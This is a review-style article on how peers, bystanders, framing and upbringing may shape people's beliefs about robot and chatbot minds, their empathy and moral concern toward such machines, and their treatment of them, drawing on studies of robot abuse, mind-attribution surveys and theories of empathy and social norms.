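# Whether social environment and peers shape attitudes toward artificial minds

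## What is being measured, and what counts as social influence

People disagree about whether a robot or chatbot can think or feel, and about whether it matters how anyone treats one. Psychologists and engineers have studied these attitudes for about two decades, at first mostly with robots and lately also with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of the disagreement can be explained without social influence, because machines differ in how they look and behave, and people differ in temperament and in how much they have used such machines. It is still an open question how much of the rest comes from other people, including parents, friends, bystanders, experts, companies and the wider culture. Here, *artificial mind* means any robot or AI system that someone believes, rightly or wrongly, thinks or feels.

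*Shelly, a Tortoise-Like Robot for One-to-Many Interaction with Children* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) presents a robot for amusement parks and kindergartens. Jason Choi, one of the developers, said in an interview that year (*Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn*, IEEE Spectrum) that when one child began to beat Shelly's shell, others joined in and enjoyed hitting it together. But he also said that children who had met Shelly in earlier tests introduced it to newcomers as a robot "that you shouldn't hit but pet".

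How people treat a robot is a poor guide to their attitude toward it, including whether they see it as a thing or a creature. In Choi's account, some of the hitters were curious how far Shelly would behave like a real animal. Some of the defenders wanted to keep playing, and hitting Shelly interrupts play because it hides in its shell for 14 seconds. These are a developer's recollections, without counts, but they are enough to support the point. Studies often merge four separate outcomes: what a person thinks the machine is, what they feel, what they judge it is owed, and what they do.

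### Four outcomes and their measures

*Mind attribution* is the judgment that something has mental states. Psychologists commonly divide it into *agency*, the capacity to plan and act, and *experience*, the capacity to sense and feel, and measure both with rating scales. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 US adults each saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, drawn from 14 AI systems and 12 other things ranging from a rock to an adult human. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each entity could make plans and exercise self-control (agency) and how far it could feel pain and pleasure (experience). Among the AI systems, average agency ratings ranged from about 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. Average experience ratings ranged from 5 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for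 Jennie. Jennie was therefore rated lowest of the AI systems in agency but highest in experience, which a single question about "having a mind" would not show.

*Anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, is a broader concept. Pauketat (2021), in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, includes both human-like physical features and mental capacities. Someone who names a vacuum cleaner and calls it "he" has anthropomorphised it, but may still be certain that it feels nothing.

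These ratings measure what people believe about AI systems, and no study of attitudes can establish whether any AI system really has a mind. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. That result would accurately describe their opinions even if those opinions were mistaken. A belief is also not false just because someone picked it up from friends. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) report in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that experts agree that no sentient AI exists yet, though most of them think one is possible. That is a claim about machines, so it needs evidence other than the public's ratings.

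*Empathy* means feeling an emotion in response to another's apparent state, and researchers usually measure it by asking people what they felt. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) had 48 adults on a US campus sit through a memory task beside a *confederate*, a member of the research team posing as a participant. The confederate, a young man, insulted a toy robot called Cozmo and finally knocked it over. Afterwards the adults rated statements such as "I felt protective of the robot" on seven-point scales. Definitions of empathy vary more than those of other attitudes. Pauketat quotes one that also includes understanding another's perspective and caring about it, so an "empathy" score in one paper can include what another would classify as mind attribution or readiness to help.

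A being has *moral standing* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. *Moral concern* is a person's judgment or feeling that a being has that standing and that people should treat it accordingly. Ladak and colleagues asked how morally wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserved. The AI systems averaged between 18 and 36 out of 100, above the rock at 12 and below the ant. They distinguished moral concern from *moral agency*, the capacity to do right or wrong. A person can blame a car for a crash, for example, without feeling concern for the car. The AI systems scored higher on moral agency.

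Researchers also measure standing by asking people to place entities in a "moral circle". Pauketat's review lists a checklist, on which people tick the entities they feel obliged to show concern for, and the Moral Expansiveness Scale, on which they assign each entity to one of several circles of concern. Placement shows more clearly than a rating how people compare entities. In an earlier study that Ladak and colleagues summarise, people put robots and artificial intelligence further from the centre than apple trees and murderers. The same person could give an AI a score of 30 out of 100, which sounds like modest concern, and place it beyond apple trees, which sounds like almost none.

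The fourth outcome is behaviour. Donation choices show whether people will act on their concern when giving to one cause leaves less money for another. Pauketat's review cites work that linked prejudice against other species with giving to human causes over nonhuman ones. But donations also depend on whether the donor trusts the charity and thinks the money would do any good. Researchers studying robots more often look at whether people mistreat them and whether people are willing to intervene when others do.

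Studies define robot "abuse" differently. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) applies the word to any action against a robot that resembles aggression between humans, whereas Tan and colleagues use a definition that requires persistent offence or physical violence. A single jeer would count as abuse under the first definition but might not under the second. Neither definition explains why people abuse robots. In *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) note that children mostly cite curiosity, enjoyment or peer pressure as reasons for abusing robots.

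### Why the outcomes come apart

Mind attribution and moral concern generally go together. Across the AI systems in the study by Ladak and colleagues, higher ratings of experience predicted higher moral standing, more than twice as strongly as ratings of agency did. But participants credited Replika, a companion chatbot, with somewhat more capacity for pleasure and pain than Tesla's self-driving car, and still gave the car a higher score for moral standing. The most likely reason, which the study did not test, is that a car is somebody's expensive property. Participants asked "How wrong would it be to harm this?" could be thinking of the owner as well as the machine. One of the adults who watched the confederate with Cozmo also cited ownership, saying the robot was "still something not his to break".

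Measures can also differ in which AI they ask about. Pauketat and colleagues measured mind attribution to a particular AI they had described to participants, but moral consideration for AI in general. A person might warm to that particular AI without warming to AI in general.

Behaviour is even further removed from attitudes. Tan and colleagues filmed their participants and also asked them what they had done. On video, 45 of the 48 set Cozmo upright after the confederate knocked it over, and 27 made some remark that discouraged him, although nobody told him outright to stop. In the survey, 21 people said they had not intervened, but 19 of them had righted the robot. Comparisons between versions of the robot also gave opposite results in the survey and on video. Where Cozmo had reacted happily or sadly to the participants' test answers, 17 of 24 people said they had intervened, against 10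 of 24 where it had been indifferent. But only 4 of 24 moved the responsive robot during the task, against 12 of 24 for the indifferent one. (Tan and colleagues suspect that a robot with no part in the task seemed easier to move aside.) These are differences of seven or eight people, and neither should carry much weight alone, but they show how the choice of measure could reverse a study's conclusion.

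The reasons participants gave for helping were just as mixed. Eighteen answers mentioned feeling bad for the robot, and eleven said that what had happened did not seem right. Fourteen mentioned wanting the robot to work, ten mentioned the good of the experiment, and nine mentioned wanting to avoid damage, including one from a person who did not have "robot repair money". Counting every rescue as moral concern would considerably overstate how common that concern was.

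Errors in the other direction are also possible, because belief and feeling may both be present but have little effect on behavior. Tan and colleagues cite research on children who believed that a robot could suffer and bullied it anyway. Pauketat mentions the "meat paradox", in which people who feel for animals still eat them.

### Two kinds of influence, and two kinds of norm

Social influence is a change that other people bring about in what someone thinks, feels, says or does. Psychologists distinguish *informational influence*, in which a person takes others' views as evidence and changes their own accordingly, from *normative influence*, in which a person changes what they say or do to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. For example, a newcomer who hears from an experienced child that Shelly is for petting has learned something about an unfamiliar object. A child who stops hitting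 Shelly because the playmates complain has learned what they will tolerate, but may have learned nothing about the tortoise.

A *social norm* is a belief about what others do (a descriptive norm) or what they approve of (an injunctive norm). If five children hit a robot while their parents frown, there is a descriptive norm in favour of hitting and an injunctive norm against it. Descriptive norms correspond only loosely to information, and injunctive norms only loosely to pressure. If everyone in a room strokes a robot, a visitor may infer that it responds to touch, or may not want to be the only one who refuses. So if showing people a norm changes their behaviour in an experiment, that result alone does not establish whether information or pressure caused the change.

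Robots are a promising place to look for both. Fraune, Šabanović and Kanda point out in *Human Group Presence, Group Characteristics, and Group Norms Affect Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) that people are especially likely to follow the norms they observe when they do not know how to act. Few people know how to act with a humanoid robot in a mall. A chatbot that someone has used every day for two years is more familiar, so results from robots may not carry over to chatbots.

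People can go along with a group in public while privately disagreeing. One participant in Tan and colleagues' experiment explained not intervening on Cozmo's behalf by writing, "Fear of being judged for caring about the robot." An observer would have mistaken this participant's concern for indifference. Seven people in the same experiment righted the robot only after the confederate had left the room, perhaps because they were embarrassed, or because they had been busy with the task, which had just ended. Presumably, people also voice sympathy they don't feel for a machine when their friends would otherwise think them callous. Informational influence should still show in private answers, while normative influence may not, although someone who repeats a view for long enough may come to hold it.

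Some outside influences on attitudes are more social than others. *Framing* means describing the same machine in different words, such as giving it a name and a life story or calling it equipment. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Pauketat and colleagues varied only the description of an AI, and calling it sentient raised mind attribution and moral consideration more than calling it autonomous did. This counts as social influence because the words came from other people, although there was no group to please. Shelly's retreat into its shell does not count, because the children were responding to the machine, even though its designers chose that behaviour. The Cozmo experiment does not count either. The confederate followed the same script in every condition while the robot's reactions varied, so the comparisons show the effect of the robot's behaviour but not of the confederate's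 example.

### Three reasons why a group agrees

Suppose the children around Shelly, the robot tortoise, all come to say that nobody should hit it. They may have persuaded or pressed one another, which is *influence*. They may have gathered there because they already liked the robot, while those who found it dull left. This is *selection*, in which people join groups that already share their views, and it can look exactly like influence. Or they may have reached the same conclusion separately, through *shared exposure* to the robot. Every child had seen it hide when struck, and the researchers had told them beforehand that it would get scared if they abused it. Choi's observations fit all three explanations, and more than one may be true at once.

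Field studies have the same problem on a larger scale. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* (Yamada, Kanda and Tomita, 2023) reports correlations between one child's abuse and another's. Fraune and colleagues found that mall visitors were more likely to approach a robot if their companions did, but these companions were mostly family and friends, who already had a lot in common.

What a study can exclude depends on its design:

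| Design | Selection | Shared exposure | Public compliance or private change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single survey of an existing group | Remains possible | Remains possible | Private answers help, but show no change |
| Observation of who acts first | Remains possible | Remains possible | Cannot tell |
| Repeated survey that starts before people join | Largely excluded | Remains possible | Can tell, if answers are confidential |
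| Random assignment to different companions, same machine behaviour | Excluded | Excluded | Cannot tell without a private measure |
| The same, with private answers and a later test alone | Excluded | Excluded | Can tell |

Timing provides only limited evidence of social influence. If a robot stalls in a corridor and two children kick it a few seconds apart, the second may be copying the first, or both may be responding to the stall. Surveys that follow people into a group deal better with selection, since they record what each person believed beforehand. They are less reliable when the machine itself changes. A software update that makes a chatbot sound warmer reaches every member at once, so their opinions may move together even if nobody has discussed it.

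Random assignment is the strongest remedy because chance, rather than the participants' preferences, decides who sits with whom. An experimenter might have a confederate treat a robot kindly in front of half the participants and roughly in front of the other half, while the robot keeps to a single script. But a kicked robot falls over, and the fall is new evidence about the robot, so the two groups see different robot behaviour as well as different treatment. A cleaner design is to have the confederate only talk, calling the robot "a poor thing" in one condition and "a stupid toy" in the other, and to ask for the participant's opinion after the confederate has left. The experimenter can also vary whether the confederate will see the answer, to distinguish the effect of information from that of social pressure.

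Giving every participant the same machine is harder with chatbots. A toy robot can run one routine for everybody, but a chatbot's replies depend on what each user types, so two people in the same condition may get rather different replies unless the experimenter fixes them in advance or shows everyone the same transcript.

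## Theories of how people come to care about machines

Psychologists and philosophers have several theories of why people might come to care about machines, but only some of these began with machines. Theories of empathy began with research on babies and rats, and the best-known theory of social norms began with how people treat one another. The theories also explain different outcomes, so one that explains why someone winces when a robot falls over may do little to explain whether that person would vote to protect it.

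### Empathy as a learned response

The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposes the theory of empathy that gives other people the largest role in shaping it, in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes* (2018). She counts a response as empathy only if another's emotion causes it and it matches that emotion, so feeling sad because a friend is sad qualifies, but wishing the friend well does not. She divides empathy into two processes. Empathy1 is automatic. For example, seeing a needle enter flesh raises an onlooker's heart rate before they have thought about it. Empathy2 is the controlled thinking that usually follows, in which the onlooker considers whether the scene is real or fictional, who the victim is and what else needs doing. This thinking can strengthen or dampen the automatic reaction.

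Hardly anyone doubts that upbringing affects Empathy2, but Heyes claims that people learn Empathy1 as well. They learn it by experiencing a feeling and its outward sign together, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to link a bell with food. A crying baby can learn the sound of distress alone, because it hears itself cry while feeling distressed. But people can't see their own expressions, so they need other people in order to learn what feelings look like on a face. Football supporters see disappointed faces around them when they are disappointed themselves. Parents imitate their babies' expressions, so a joyful baby sees what joy looks like. In the observations of Western families that Heyes cites, matching expressions occurred about once a minute during face-to-face contact, and the parent was copying the baby in 79% of cases.

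The rival view is that evolution supplied the matching mechanism. Preston and de Waal, in *Empathy* (2002), propose that perceiving another's state activates the observer's own representations of that state, which then trigger the associated bodily responses. Decety, Norman and colleagues (2012), in *A neurobehavioral evolutionary perspective on the mechanisms underlying empathy*, trace empathy to parental care. Young mammals survive only if adults notice their distress and feel moved to act. This motive can spread the parents' genes even if they cannot recognise relatives, so it can also extend to friends and strangers. Decety and colleagues cite rats that freed a trapped cagemate even when they could have gone first to a container of chocolate chips, which they then typically shared. Their argument is about mammals, but if it is right, a robot with a baby's face and a whimper might trigger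 a response that evolved for infants.

Newborns should be a good test of whether empathy is learned, because they have had so little time to learn. They do cry when they hear other newborns cry. Heyes replies that by then they have heard a good deal of their own crying, and that they respond less to older babies, whose cries sound different from theirs. In one study, newborns responded most to recordings of their own cries. Another study found the reverse, which Heyes attributes to the novelty of the other babies' cries. She may be right, but neither result is a strong test of her theory, because it can explain both.

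The animal evidence also doesn't fully support either side. Heyes cites experiments in which rodents reacted fearfully to another's electric shock only if they had been shocked before. But in one of the studies she cites, published by Russell Church in 1959, even rats that had never been shocked pressed a food lever less while another rat was being shocked. The effect soon wore off in those rats, and it was strongest in rats that had earlier been shocked at the same moment as another rat. Experience clearly matters a great deal, but rats seem to react somewhat to another rat's shock even without it.

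Evidence from adults shows more clearly that empathy can change. In a 1982 experiment that Heyes describes, Basil Englis and colleagues repeatedly gave participants a pleasant experience as they watched someone in distress. After 16 trials, participants' facial and bodily responses showed indifference to the other person's feelings, or even reactions that the researchers called "envious" and "sadistic". Heyes concludes that adults can learn to empathise with a wider or narrower range of beings, and she includes "people who are wary of robots" among those who could change. But the experiment does not show where the original response came from, since training can alter inborn reactions too.

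Automatic empathy for an expression that the observer has had no chance to link with a feeling would count against Heyes's theory. So would evidence that people learn matching responses, such as pain at another's pain, more easily than mismatched ones, such as pleasure at it. She reports finding no convincing case of either. The evolved view would be weakened if the matching itself, and not just its strength, depended on how people were raised.

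Recent studies of young children have not settled this. *Infant Emotional Mimicry of Strangers* found that infants' mimicry of happy faces correlated with their parents' mimicry and empathy, as Heyes would expect, but their mimicry of angry and fearful faces did not. Parents also pass on genes, so the positive result fits both theories. Norscia, Caselli and colleagues (2025), in *Is it a Match?*, observed children aged 10 to 36 months at a nursery in Turin and found that they caught smiles and yawns from one another regardless of where their parents came from. This counts slightly against a theory that predicts cultural variation, although the children all lived in the same city and attended the same nursery.

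For machines, the practical difference concerns unfamiliar signals. Suppose a robot indicates damage with a pulsing blue light. On Heyes's account, the light should have little emotional effect on people at first, but someone who has repeatedly been startled as it pulses should begin to flinch at it. The same should hold for any signal that reliably coincides with the feeling. Preston and de Waal also give past experience and teaching a role, so a successful demonstration would not refute them, but it would show that designers can produce automatic empathy without giving a machine a baby's face.

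In *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, Chin, Haring and Kim (2023) build on Heyes's suggestion that empathy is changeable, proposing that more contact with robots could reshape people's empathy for them. They also review brain-imaging work in which several regions showed similar activity when people watched scenes of humans and of robots. Both theories predict this similarity, because a circuit can respond to robots whether it was built by genes or by learning. "Mirror neurons", brain cells that respond both to doing something and to seeing it done, do not settle which theory is right either. A review of 52 papers led by Soukayna Bekkali and Peter Enticott, reported in The Psychologist, found little evidence that these cells are the basis of human empathy.

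### Catching empathy from a bystander

Heyes describes how a person learns to respond to someone in distress. People could also learn by watching how a third person responds. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*. Female participants watched videos of people receiving painful electrical stimulation. Before rating how bad she felt on a scale from 0 to 100, each participant saw what looked like another observer's rating. The researchers had generated these ratings, and set them consistently above the participant's own starting level in one group and below it in the other.

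Participants' ratings moved towards the ones they saw, upwards in one group and downwards in the other. The shift persisted in a later session, when they rated new victims without seeing anyone else's ratings. In the brain-scanning version of the experiment, which had 26 women in each group, those who had seen strong empathy also became willing to spend more time helping the victim, from about 21 minutes to about 26. The group that had seen weak empathy showed no reliable change in willingness to help.

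Zhou and colleagues explain the shift with a standard model of learning, in which people revise an expectation in proportion to how wrong it was:

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (observed rating − old prediction)

If a participant expects the other observer to give a rating of 40 and sees 60, the error is 20, and with a learning rate of 0.2 her next prediction will be 44. In the best-fitting model, these errors also accumulate and push her own ratings up or down, with recent errors counting for more. So people should learn a lot from a bystander whose reaction surprises them, such as a hardened engineer who is upset about a broken robot, and nothing from one who reacts exactly as expected.

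One alternative explanation is that people's ratings move towards whatever number they have just seen. To check this, Zhou and colleagues ran a version of the experiment in which participants knew that the ratings came from a computer. Participants learned to predict the computer's ratings about as well as a person's, but their own feelings followed the computer's ratings less closely. Seeing numbers may therefore explain some of the shift, but not all of it. The size of the shift was also unrelated to participants' scores on questionnaires about conformity and the wish to look good, which makes mere compliance less likely but doesn't rule it out. A larger limitation is that all the victims were human. Participants had no reason to doubt that the people in the videos could feel pain, whereas it is disputed whether robots can.

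### Automatic social responses to machines

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford, emphasized the role of the machines themselves. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they argued that people automatically treat computers and television much as they treat other people. In one experiment behind the book, participants worked with a desktop computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they answered the questions on the same computer than when they used a different one, as if to spare its feelings. The participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

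In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Youngme Moon later explained such results as "mindless" behaviour. When a machine uses words, responds to what a person does and fills a role that people usually fill, such as tutor, it triggers a familiar social script. The person follows the script without considering that the machine is not a person. Nass and Moon denied that this amounts to anthropomorphism, because the participants did not believe that the computer had feelings. The theory therefore explains courtesy towards machines much better than moral concern for them.

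Nass and another colleague, Scott Brave, argue that the response to speech evolved. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* (Festerling and Siraj, 2021) quotes a passage in which they describe humans as having become "voice-activated" over 200,000 years. But even if the response is ancient, people have to learn many of the social rules involved from others, such as that it is rude to criticise a tutor to their face. On this theory, society teaches people how to treat each other, and machines trigger the same behaviour without any further influence from friends or bystanders.

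The theory would fail if social responses to a machine depended mainly on what people had heard about it, or faded once they had grown used to it, because the responses would then not be automatic in the sense that Reeves and Nass intended. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and did not find the effect ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors", another name for the theory). She suggests that people may respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. One failed replication cannot show which change over three decades was responsible, but it is a good reason not to assume that findings about computers in the 1990s, or about chatbots now, will last.

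### Why some people see more mind than others

People disagree about machines largely because they respond to them differently. Festerling and Siraj list studies in which responses varied with personality, age, cultural background, previous experience of technology, and the need for company or control. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo had already offered an explanation of this variation in *On Seeing Human* (2007). Their explanation covers all anthropomorphism, including that of pets, gods and the weather.

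The theory begins with people's knowledge of what it is like to be human, which they acquire early and which is far more detailed than their knowledge of what it is like to be anything else. When something puzzling moves or speaks, they therefore reason from the human case first, then correct the result if they know enough about the thing and make the effort. An engineer who hears a robot groan can attribute the sound to a worn gear, but a visitor without that knowledge can interpret it only as they would a human groan.

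Two motives determine how much people draw on their knowledge of humans to make sense of machines. One is the wish to understand and predict their surroundings, which Epley and colleagues call effectance. A machine that behaves erratically should seem more human than a reliable one, because attributing a mood to it gives people some explanation for its behavior. The other motive is the wish for company. In a small 2008 study by Epley and colleagues, lonelier people were more likely to describe gadgets in human terms, including an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner.

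Culture and upbringing have an influence at all three points. They affect which non-human things a person deals with and which explanations of those things are available, including religious ideas about what has a spirit. They affect how uncomfortable people are with uncertainty. They also shape how people form attachments and how closely they live with others, and so how much company they look for elsewhere. In this theory, the influence of others is therefore mostly slow and indirect. A friend's opinion of a chatbot matters if it supplies knowledge, for instance that the program is predicting words, but the theory does not include the wish to agree with the friend as a separate factor.

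Each part of the theory can be tested. Anthropomorphism should fall when people are given a good mechanical explanation, when the machine becomes more predictable, or when they have some human company. If a range of good studies found that lonely and well-connected people saw equal amounts of mind in the same machine, researchers would have to drop the company motive, but they could keep the other two parts. The theory as a whole is hard to refute because of this flexibility, and because its three causes each vary with personality, situation, development and culture, so it can explain almost any difference between two groups. It is therefore more useful for suggesting experiments than for explaining results afterwards.

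The theory explains why someone thinks a machine feels, but not why that belief tends to go with moral concern, as it did in the ratings Ladak and colleagues collected.

### Acting on what others expect

People may also treat a machine well or badly without having any view about its mind. *The Grammar of Society* (2006), by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, gives a precise theory of this kind of behaviour. She defines a social norm as a rule that enough members of a group know about and would prefer to follow if they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and think enough others believe they ought to follow it and may punish them if they do not (a normative expectation). Her definition is stricter than the usual one, which requires only one of these expectations.

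A norm differs from a personal moral conviction because people's preference for following it depends on what others do and think. Someone who refuses to kick a robot because they think kicking is wrong will refuse in any company, but someone who is following a norm will stop refusing when they discover that everybody else kicks it and nobody minds. An observer who saw each person refuse only once could not tell the two motives apart.

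Small differences between people can produce large differences between groups. Suppose one child in a group of five will hit a robot unprompted, a second will join in once one child is hitting it, a third once two are, a fourth once three are, and the last once four are. All five end up hitting the robot. If the second child were slightly more cautious and waited until two others were hitting it, only the first child would hit it. The two groups have almost identical attitudes, but a researcher who counted blows would conclude that the first group was much crueler.

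A norm can affect people only if they see that it applies, which is seldom obvious with a new kind of machine. Most adults know one set of rules for animals and another for other people's property. When someone kicks a robot, a bystander might stop them by saying either "you're hurting it," which invokes the rules for animals, or "you'll break it," which invokes the rules for property. Only the first remark presents the robot as a possible victim.

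To test whether a norm governs how people treat a machine, a researcher would change what they expect of others without changing the machine or their private opinion of it. If they still treated the machine the same way, no norm was at work. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao ran a similar test with people dividing money in *Do the Right Thing* (2009). When what others did conflicted with what others thought right, participants mostly followed what others did. If that carries over to robots, a sign asking visitors to be gentle will have little effect when the crowd is being rough. But sharing money has old and familiar norms, and there may not yet be any for treating robots.

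Bicchieri's theory is about conduct, so it can explain why people pet a robot tortoise but not why they would grieve for it. A norm could still lead to concern indirectly, because people who have treated a machine gently for years may look for a reason for their behavior and decide that the machine has feelings.

### When agreement is evidence

Informational influence is often reasonable. How far other people's opinions should change a belief depends on how much better informed those people are and whether they reached their opinions independently.

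Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to the claim that a certain AI system can feel. Suppose also that each of their peers is 1.5 times likelier to agree with the claim if it is true than if it is false. For instance, 60% of such peers might agree if the system could feel, and 40% if it could not. The rule for combining these figures, Bayes' theorem, is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. Each independent peer who agrees multiplies the odds by 1.5, so three of them give

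0.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 0.84

and odds of 0.84 correspond to a probability of 0.84 / 1.84, or about 46%. If the three are all repeating one source, such as a video that they all watched, the person has really heard from only one witness. The odds are then 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and the probability is about 27%. The gap grows quickly with the size of the group:

| Peers who agree | If independent | If all repeat one source |
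|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 10 | 94% | 27% |

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found that many participants in estimation tasks treated overlapping reports as separate. Someone who made that mistake here would be 46% confident when the evidence supported only 27%, without feeling any pressure to conform.

The figure of 1.5 is an assumption, and it may be too high for many peers. A chatbot that talks fluently about its feelings would convince many users that it has them, whether or not it does. If users are equally likely to be convinced either way, the multiplier is 1, and the person's estimate should stay at 20% even if a thousand of them agree. Shared exposure causes the same problem as a shared source, because one impressive performance can mislead everyone who saw it.

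Disagreement is also evidence, and its weight depends on how readily people agree. With the 60% and 40% above, one dissenter cancels one supporter, so three in favour and one against leave the probability at 36%. If the peers were more easily convinced, so that 90% would agree with a true claim and 60% with a false one, each supporter would still multiply the odds by 1.5, but each dissenter would divide them by four. Three supporters and one dissenter would then lower the probability from its starting value to about 17%.

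An experimenter could separate the effect of information from that of social pressure by telling participants that three people got their opinion from the same source. Participants who are weighing evidence should then shift their views less, while those who want to fit in should respond only to the number of people. Participants who overlook the shared source would also respond to the number, so the experimenter would need to check that everyone had understood it.

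### Standing through relationships

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, two philosophers of technology, doubt that a being's moral standing depends on facts about what it is, such as whether it is conscious. The usual approach is to establish those facts first and then work out how to treat the being. They argue that this order is backwards, and that moral standing arises in the relations between a being and those who live with it. Coeckelbergh set out the view in *Robot Rights?* (2010), and Gunkel developed his own version in *Robot Rights* (2018).

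This is partly a claim about how people behave. Few owners investigate a rabbit's mind before deciding whether to keep it as a pet or eat it. Chin and colleagues mention soldiers who described damaged bomb-disposal robots as "injured", and hitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked through several countries for more than a year before unknown attackers destroyed it. A study of the reaction on social media found strong negative feeling. The soldiers presumably knew the robots were machines, so their shared history may have mattered more to them than any theory of robot minds. But some of this may be a figure of speech, as when a driver says the car died.

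Researchers could test the descriptive claim by giving two groups identical robots and the same information about how they work, then having only one group live with theirs for a month. If the relational view is right, that group should show more moral concern even if their beliefs about the robot's capacity to feel have not changed. If concern rose only in people who had come to think the robot could feel, beliefs about its mind would explain the increase.

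The other part is a normative claim: relations are also what *ought* to decide who has standing. Gunkel gives several reasons for giving up the search for a qualifying property. Philosophers cannot agree on which property matters or on what words such as "consciousness" mean. Nobody can observe another's consciousness directly, even in humans. And those who already have standing have always set the entrance requirements, often to their own advantage. Following the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, he thinks that an encounter with another makes a moral demand on people before they know what the other is. (He would therefore resist any suggestion that standing is a prize for the majority to award.)

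Evidence about how people behave cannot establish this second claim, because the fact that people extend concern to those they know does not show that they are right to do so, or right to withhold it from strangers. Critics also object that whether a being can suffer does not depend on how others regard it. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors believed that newborns did not feel pain as adults do. If the babies were in pain, the doctors' belief did not reduce it. Similarly, if a whole town loved a robot that felt nothing, their love would not make it able to feel.

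Steve Torrance makes a version of this objection in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics* (2014). He defends the realist view that there is a fact about whether a being is conscious, so a society can be mistaken by including things that aren't conscious or leaving out beings that are. A relational theory has difficulty even describing such mistakes. If moral standing comes from relationships, it is unclear what a conscious machine would be missing if it were locked in a laboratory and nobody had met it or cared about it.

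Gunkel can reply that people cannot find out the facts the realist relies on, and have to decide how to treat machines without them. That is a serious practical problem, but it does not show that there are no such facts. The doctors of the 1980s were uncertain too, and they needed better evidence about pain. Relationships may give people other reasons to be careful with machines. If a widower talks to a companion robot every evening, smashing it would be cruel to him, whatever is going on inside the robot, but it would not follow that the robot has moral standing of its own.

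## What children believe about machines, and what they take from adults

Several of these theories predict that upbringing affects how people see machines. Researchers usually look for this effect by asking children of different ages about the same robot. If young children think it can feel and adults think it can't, children may be absorbing the adult view from the people around them, but they also mature and get to know machines for themselves.

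### How beliefs about robots change with age

Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, report three studies of children in the US and Canada, 415 in all, and one of 156 US adults. In the first, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard a story with cartoon pictures, in which a boy called Matt pushed Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. For some children Drew was another boy, for others a humanoid robot, and for the rest a toy bear. The children said whether each act had hurt Drew, and whether Drew could do such things as plan, remember, feel afraid and feel happy. Anyone who answered yes then chose "a teeny bit", "a little bit" or "a lot", which gave a score from 0 to 3. The adults answered the same questions online. The average scores were:

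| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, according to children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Agency, according to adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience, according to children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Experience, according to adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Hurt by Matt, according to children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Hurt by Matt, according to adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Adults credited the robot with a fair amount of planning and memory, but with hardly more feeling than the bear. Children thought Matt had hurt the robot nearly as much as he had hurt the boy, and wanted him punished about as severely. But they also rated the bear's hurt at 2.04 out of 3, so some may have been playing along with the story or saying yes to most questions.

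In the second child study, 148 children aged 5 to 10 judged all three versions of Drew. The researchers asked whether it was okay to push or insult Drew, rather than whether Matt had hurt him. This is a better measure of moral standing, because a child could think that a robot suffers and not mind. Older children saw less feeling in the robot, compared with the boy, and more readily accepted its mistreatment. However, their moral judgments changed less than a third as much with age as their judgments about feelings. Some ten-year-olds evidently thought it was wrong to push the robot over even though they believed it felt little.

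The last study tested whether children would give something up for a robot. Each of 151 children, again aged 5 to 10, received four tokens at a time and could keep them towards a prize or give them to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. Older children gave the robot fewer tokens relative to the boy, though the statistical evidence was borderline. Across all ages, gifts to the robot did not differ reliably from gifts to the boy or the bear. Some children gave tokens to the rock. An experimenter was watching, which Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge may have made the children more generous. If so, their gifts partly reflected how they wanted an adult to see them.

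Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, found a similar decline with age for machines that many children already knew. They showed 127 children aged 4 to 11 short videos of an Amazon Alexa speaker, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and Nao, a humanoid robot. The children lived in or near a small university city in the northeastern US, and most had highly educated parents. About 82% knew Alexa and 69% knew the Roomba, but only 11% knew Nao. On a scale from 0 to 3, the children gave Nao an average of 1.19 for mental abilities such as thinking, Alexa 1.06 and the Roomba 0.66. For experiences such as pain, hunger and fear, Nao averaged 0.83 and the Roomba 0.35. Scores fell with each year of age by about 0.2 points for experiences and 0.16 for mental abilities.

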